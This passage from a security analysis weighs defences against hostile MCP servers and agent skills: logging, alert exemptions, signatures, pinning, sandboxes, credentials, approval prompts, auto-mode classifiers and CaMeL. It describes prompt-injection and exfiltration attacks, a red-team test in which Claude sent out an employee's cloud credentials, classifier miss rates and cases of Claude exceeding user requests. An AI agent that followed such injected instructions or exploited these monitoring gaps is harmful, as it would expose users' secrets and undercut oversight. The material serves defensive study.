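Elastic recommends combining Anthropic's audit log, which can show that someone connected an MCP server, with the agent's logs, which show which tools the agent then called. Niemi describes how Elastic's security team collects logs from Claude Code and Cowork to see what agents are doing and why. Defenders still have to infer some of the reasons, because a log can show what a model received and what it did next, but not which sentence led to the action.

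#### Why skills are harder to trace

A call to an MCP tool is a separate event with a tool name and inputs. A local server runs as its own process, so if its code starts a shell, the process tree shows the server between the agent and the shell.

A skill without scripts has no process of its own, because the agent follows its instructions using its ordinary shell tool. The process tree looks the same as it would if the user had asked for those commands. The skill may also take effect many steps after the agent read it.

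The agent's logs may show that it used a skill, but not always which one. In Cowork, skills that don't come from Anthropic appear under a placeholder name unless the organisation has chosen to capture tool details. An investigator may therefore need other evidence. Detection.FYI's *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*, a copy of one of Elastic's detection rules with advice for analysts, recommends reviewing the installed skills and conversation history when OpenClaw sets off an alert. Even a saved copy of the skill may not show what the agent read if the skill sent it to a web page that has since changed, as in AIR's test.

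MCP isn't always easier to trace. A poisoned tool description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls the tool, in which case the logs won't contain a call to it.

#### What the logs miss, and what they expose

Agent logs can record what the agent sent to a server, but not everything the server's code did with it. The hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent would not have appeared in those logs, so finding them would have required network records or the mail service's logs.

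Detailed logs are also valuable to thieves. The attack on Cursor's marketplace began with stored agent sessions that contained credentials. An organisation that records full prompts and tool results therefore has to protect those records about as carefully as it protects credentials. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector never to read prompts or file contents, partly to protect employees' privacy, but as a result it can't show why an agent acted.

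### How well the older advice fits agents

CISA's guide appeared nine months before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the guide's logging recommendations apply to agents with little change. It recommends keeping detailed logs, including command lines and PowerShell activity, in a central store where an intruder can't change or delete them. Agent logs belong there too, because a hostile MCP server on the user's laptop has the user's rights and may be able to tamper with local files.

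Baselines are harder to adapt to agents. CISA expects automated tools to work at predictable times, on predictable machines and through particular accounts. A nightly backup does, but an agent's work changes with every request, and a new skill can suddenly change how it behaves. A baseline for each agent could still help detect rare events, such as the first time an agent reads the password store. Running the agent under a separate account would also let analysts tell its actions from its user's in records that include the account name.

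CISA also advises organisations to choose a small set of administrative tools and to block or raise alerts on the rest. A programming agent needs a shell, so following this advice can't remove the main tool a hostile skill would use. But few developers need a certificate manager to download files. When Sophos blocked Codex from using one this way, the user could presumably still have downloaded the Python installer with a browser. Blocking rarely needed functions causes little inconvenience and removes some of an intruder's options.

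Application allowlisting, which permits only approved programs to run, has a similar limit. It can stop a hostile skill from launching an unknown program, but it can't stop an approved agent from using an approved utility to read the wrong file.

### Should security teams exempt known agents?

One reason to allow exemptions is to save analysts' time. As with marketplace scanners, most alerts are false, and analysts who see the same harmless alert every day may stop reading it carefully. Elastic's documentation recommends an exception when a correctly written rule fires on activity that an organisation knows is safe.

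Security Arsenal, a security vendor, applies this idea to credential access, advising organisations to downgrade or suppress alerts when the parent process is a verified coding agent. HawkinsOperations, a small site about detection work, describes a narrower exemption that covers only PowerShell processes started by specific Codex programs in known locations. The site argues that a real malicious program wouldn't match the exemption and would stay visible. That argument is reasonable for separate malware, but a hostile skill would still benefit from the exemption.

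Elastic argues that defenders should not automatically close an alert just because Claude or Cursor is in the process tree. One of its detection rules singles out endpoint alerts where an AI tool is among the ancestor processes. Sophos expects to adjust some rules for known agents and keep others unchanged, because the actions those rules catch are risky no matter who or what starts them.

The right choice depends partly on costs. If reviewing an alert costs $15 of an analyst's time and missing a theft costs $50,000, reviewing pays for itself when more than about one alert in 3,300 is a real theft that the analyst would catch in time. In Intezer's data, about one AI-related alert in 4,900 was a real attack, so reviewing every such alert wouldn't pay for itself at these costs. But that average covers very different alerts. An alert about stored passwords is probably more likely to be a real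 attack than one about an ordinary shell, and missing it would probably cost more.

A blocking rule involves a different trade-off because it stops the action without waiting for an analyst. Exempting an agent from the rule removes that protection entirely, but keeping the rule makes some developers' agents fail at legitimate tasks, such as automating a browser session the user is already logged in to.

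This evidence supports keeping strict rules for stored credentials, startup programs and unexpected tunnels, even when a known agent started the process. Defenders can log ordinary shell starts without raising an alert, and analysts can consult the log when something more serious happens. Elastic already has a rule of this kind for processes that AI tools start.

Any necessary exception should be limited to a specific action by a specific agent. For example, Claude Code sometimes reads its own login token from the Mac's keychain, which Elastic notes is documented, expected behaviour. A security team could reasonably exempt that read. But a hostile skill could then cause the same read without raising an alert, so the team would still need to detect the token leaving the machine.

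## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit the damage most reliably, because they work even if nobody has recognised a tool as hostile. However, they take time to set up, and they break some legitimate tasks. Signatures, private catalogues and pinned versions can keep out hostile code but do little about hostile text. Asking the user to approve each command protects less than it seems to, since people in one large test caught only about one in seven dangerous commands.

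### Signatures and private catalogues

A digital signature lets an installer check that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. A marketplace can also verify who holds the key.

These checks work best against impostors and tampered copies. The attacker who put a hostile Claude Code extension into Cursor's marketplace cache didn't have Anthropic's publishing account, so an editor that required Anthropic's signature would probably have rejected the file. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher has good intentions. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmless versions and the hostile one with the same key.

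A signature also covers only what is in the package. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes two risks in any outside component, hostile code and hostile text. Signatures, pinned versions and source review address only the code. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then load a poisoned README file into the model's context.

The extra work falls mostly on publishers, who have to prove their identity and look after a key. Many MCP servers are probably hobby projects, and some of their developers might stop publishing rather than do this.

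An organisation can also keep a private catalogue and let its agents install tools only from there. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends running servers locally where possible and listing them in an internal registry. NSA also advises organisations to give MCP servers their strictest code review, and warns that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

A short list makes careful review practical. If a company wants 40 tools and a reviewer spends three hours on each, the first round takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. At the same pace, reviewing the 21,643 servers in the official registry would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of work. Automatic scanners can't replace this review in a public marketplace, because most of their alerts there would be false.

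The company has to repeat some of the review whenever a tool changes. If reviews are slow, employees may install tools some other way, so the company also needs a technical block on tools outside the catalogue. Reviewers also miss things. Anthropic recommends testing tools from outside its own reviewed directory with fake data in a contained environment. This would expose a tool that misbehaves immediately, but not one that starts misbehaving after the trial.

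### Pinned versions

Pinning keeps a tool at one version, so a new release has no effect until someone chooses to install it. This matters most for local MCP servers, which may otherwise fetch new code each time they start. Help Net Security reports that skills are usually static files that the user updates by hand.

A user can't pin a remote server to a fixed version. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without another approval, and that users often don't hear about these changes.

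A pinned local server can also change its behaviour. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages. A single pinned version can contain both descriptions, so pinning might not have helped. An agent application could compare each description with the one the user first accepted and ask the user again if they differ, but the applications Li and Gao examined didn't do this.

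The main drawback of pinning is that it also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. A company that pins 40 tools and then forgets about them is less exposed to hostile updates, but it may keep running versions with known flaws.

### Sandboxes for files and network

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code's shell tool in October 2025 and described it in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The operating system enforces the limits on the shell and on every program the shell starts. Commands can change files only in the working folder. Their network traffic must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

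Limiting what an agent can do is a good defense against living-off-the-land techniques, because any download program or scripting engine the agent starts has the same limits. The defender doesn't have to judge whether a particular use of curl is suspicious.

The file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with free network access could send out the user's SSH keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

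In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes could not detect the theft. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped it.

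#### Approved addresses

A network limit can fail if the attacker has an account with an approved service. Claude Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which had to be able to contact Anthropic's service. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files through that service to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The network proxy let the data through because the destination was on the approved list.

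Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying that machine's own session token. Anthropic now regards approving a domain as giving permission to use everything the domain offers. A programmer's list of approved domains is therefore probably permissive, since it is likely to include GitHub, where anyone can open an account and receive files.

#### What stays outside, and what it costs

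A sandbox protects the machine only from programs inside it. Anthropic's sandbox software can enclose MCP servers, but the company moved local servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because some have to work with databases or other programs on the computer, and updates to the virtual machine broke others. A hostile local server therefore has the same access as it would in Claude Desktop, even though Claude's own code runs in isolation.

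Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Cowork's virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from endpoint detection software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

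### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Credentials are safest when the agent never holds them. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, its sandbox contains no GitHub token. Git, the program that manages versions of code, sends its requests to a proxy, using a limited credential that works only there. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that a change goes to the branch the user chose, and then attaches the real token. A hostile skill would find no GitHub token to steal in the sandbox, but it could still send bad code to that branch.

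Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session. That token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's login.

Short-lived credentials help most when a theft goes unnoticed. The cloned Paperclip skills were hostile for about three weeks before Zenity Labs found them. A thief who stole a permanent key at the start could have used it until the owner revoked it. If the thief had stolen a token that lasted an hour, they would have had to act within the hour or steal another.

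Someone has to choose the permissions, build or buy the proxy, and deal with tasks that stop when a token expires. MCP doesn't require anyone to do this work. According to the NSA, authorization is optional in the protocol, and the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire. Help Net Security reports that Noma often finds agents running under a shared account with broad access, so any successful attack gains all of that account's access.

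### Command rules and user approval

A command allowlist names the commands that an agent may run without asking. While a rule can be as narrow as permitting one code formatter, one that permits any Python command allows almost everything, because Python can read files, open network connections and start other programs.

Broad rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026, 5% allow every command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so between about a quarter and a half of users have a rule this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

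Anthropic now sets aside the broadest rules in auto mode, a setting described below, but warns that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly warns that incomplete or outdated lists may let agents run commands beyond their intended rights. People have also found ways around approval lists. Narrow lists also take work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the healthcare company Garner Health describes a tedious cycle of adding commands by hand and watching the agent's combined commands fail.

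#### How well people review commands

If no rule covers a command, the application asks the user to approve it. Anthropic's earlier posts reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and its August 2026 post reported 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay more attention when there is something substantial to read.

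Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much stronger evidence. The testers worked on a coding task and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. At one point, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

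The testers got worse as the prompts went on. They had reasons to be careless, since they were working in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and a wrong answer couldn't hurt them. But those reasons were the same throughout a session, so they don't readily explain the decline. Neither does Anthropic's interest in the result, which it published to justify a change to its product.

#### Automatic review

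Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its paid plans for individuals and small teams. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier judges each risky action in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the text that tools return, so instructions on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. Another check scans the returned text and adds a warning for the agent if it finds suspicious instructions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

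The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Other tests give different miss rates:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its user's request | 17% |
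| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most realistic, but it is also the least precise because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

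Auto mode causes users little disruption. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and the agent can usually find another way to proceed. Anthropic concedes that someone who already reviews every command carefully would arguably lose protection by switching to auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude without it, or about two in 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, the test shows very little about what auto mode adds.

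Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, which suggests that a reviewer can stop most attacks that get past a model. The researchers used their own browser tools, without the safeguards built into either company's browser products, so neither rate applies to those products as people normally use them.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

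Even with the safeguards above, hostile text can reach the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such text away from that model. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model that plans and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads it but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the landlord's address in her email and send him the electricity bill.

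1. The planning model reads her request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the address, attaches the bill and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planning model never sees the emails.
3. The reading model extracts the address from the emails. It can return a value to the interpreter but can't call a tool.
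4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. It checks these labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

A hostile email can't add a step that reads the user's SSH keys, because the program already exists and has no such step. It could still make the reading model return the wrong address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what the rules in the last step should block. That protection depends on the quality of the rules, which someone has to write.

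#### How well it works

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attack cases per model in each condition:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With their extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
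| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL, one agent treated some text as untrusted data but copied it into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The extended version sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter prevents them from being mixed.

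Two older models account for most of CaMeL's average benefit. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show immunity to an attacker who adapts. A structural limit is more valuable against such an attacker, because rewording the text doesn't give the attacker a new way to add steps.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write its program before seeing any results, so it can't adjust to unexpected ones. The researchers also had to add the exact output format to every tool's description.

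#### Why it helps less against a hostile publisher

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description goes straight to the planning model. A hostile skill would too if the developer let the planner read its instructions. The design protects users well against strangers whose emails and web pages the agent reads, but much less against the publishers of installed tools. To protect against publishers too, a developer would have to review the tool descriptions or write new ones.

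#### Browsers

Browser work is harder to plan in advance because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write one long program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in a standard test with simpler tools.

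Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance if a task counts as done when any of five attempts works. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens. A related design called Fides, which calls the planner again at every step, used about 30 times as many.

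An attacker can also exploit the program's branches. If one branch closes cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice may get the agent to click it. Some of these attacks got past the extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried. The attacker can choose only among actions already in the program, but a single click on a web page can do a lot.

### A browser skill that turns hostile

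Suppose a developer installs a skill that lets her agent operate a browser. The package contains written instructions, a small program that controls the browser, and a link to an online setup guide. The publisher runs the project honestly for two months, then sells it to someone who wants to steal logins. The new owner can put hostile instructions in a new version of the package, or add them to the online guide without changing the package.

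Pinning stops the first attack. A careful user pins both the version number and a hash, a value calculated from the package's contents. The installer then ignores new versions, and it rejects the pinned version if the owner has altered it, because the hash no longer matches.

The fingerprint covers the package, including its link to the online guide, but not the guide itself. If the guide changes, the fingerprint still matches, and the agent reads whatever is at the address that day. AIR exploited this gap in its test. The developer could close it by copying the guide into the package and removing the link, but her copy would slowly go out of date.

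| Safeguard | If the package changes | If the online guide changes |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Accepts it, if the new owner got the key | Doesn't cover the guide |
| Private catalogue | Holds the update until a reviewer approves it | Helps only if reviewers reject skills with outside instructions |
| Pinned version | Blocks it | No effect |
| Sandbox | Limits access to files, but the browser needs a wide choice of websites | The same |
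| Narrow credentials | Limit which accounts the thief can reach | The same |
| Approval or automatic review | May catch the agent's commands, but not everything the skill's program does | May catch the agent's commands |
| Separate planning and reading models | Little help if the planner trusts the skill | Keeps the guide from adding steps if only the reading model sees it |

Limiting the skill to a short list of approved domains would make its browser nearly useless, and a browser without any logins couldn't do much of the work she wants. A separate browser profile, logged in only to the sites the task requires, is probably the best compromise. It has to be in a sandbox or under another user account, because otherwise the skill's program could open her main profile. She would have to log in to those sites again, but the skill's new owner would get access to only two or three of her accounts.

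### Who is supposed to do all this?

#### What governments ask for

The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May as joint guidance with NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organisations that build or use agents never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

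They also warn against checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. In one scenario, a company gives a customer-support agent a third-party scheduling component without reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker takes over the component and uses old permission decisions to reach customer accounts. Checking permissions at each request would make this attack harder, but the software would be slower and more complicated.

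The advice on low-risk tasks is sensible but hard to reconcile with how people use agents. A programmer's laptop often holds keys to the company's servers, so a programming agent running there may have access to those servers even when its task is trivial. Taken literally, the advice would rule out many current uses unless the agent ran in a sandbox without those keys.

The NSA's guidance on MCP followed on 20 May (NSA, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, also has a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission.

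#### What is binding

The recommendations in the joint guide and NSA's document are not legally binding on their own. An employer could require its staff to follow them, or a customer could write them into a contract.

The MCP specification and its security guidance use stronger words, such as that a server that uses authorization "must" verify every incoming request. But these rules only define a correct implementation of the protocol, and a hostile publisher can ignore them. The documentation acknowledges that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* explains that the specification leaves these security choices to the developers of applications, clients and servers.

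#### Dividing the work

Users can choose which tools to install, which folders to share and which accounts to connect. But evidence from permission prompts suggests that they are bad at judging individual commands, and people who don't program have even less knowledge to judge them with. Anthropic assumes most Claude Code users are developers, so Claude Code asks them about some shell commands. Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead, because Anthropic doesn't expect its typical user to be able to read shell commands.

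Developers of agent applications are in the best position to act because they set the defaults, and only they can fix some flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a downloaded project contained a settings file that started a program. Claude Code read the file before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so being careful at the prompt could not have prevented the attack. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

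Marketplaces can verify publishers, hold back suspicious updates and remove hostile tools. Removing a listing, as in the July campaign on skills.sh, leaves installed copies in place, so marketplaces could also warn people who have already installed the tool. To do this, the marketplace or the agent application would have to record who installed what, which some users would dislike.

The protocol's maintainers can turn some of the advice into requirements. For example, they could require tokens to expire and applications to ask the user for approval again when a tool's description changes. Honest developers would have more work, and users would see more prompts, which they might learn to ignore. Hostile servers wouldn't comply, but the rule about asking again would apply to the user's own application, so it could still protect her from them.
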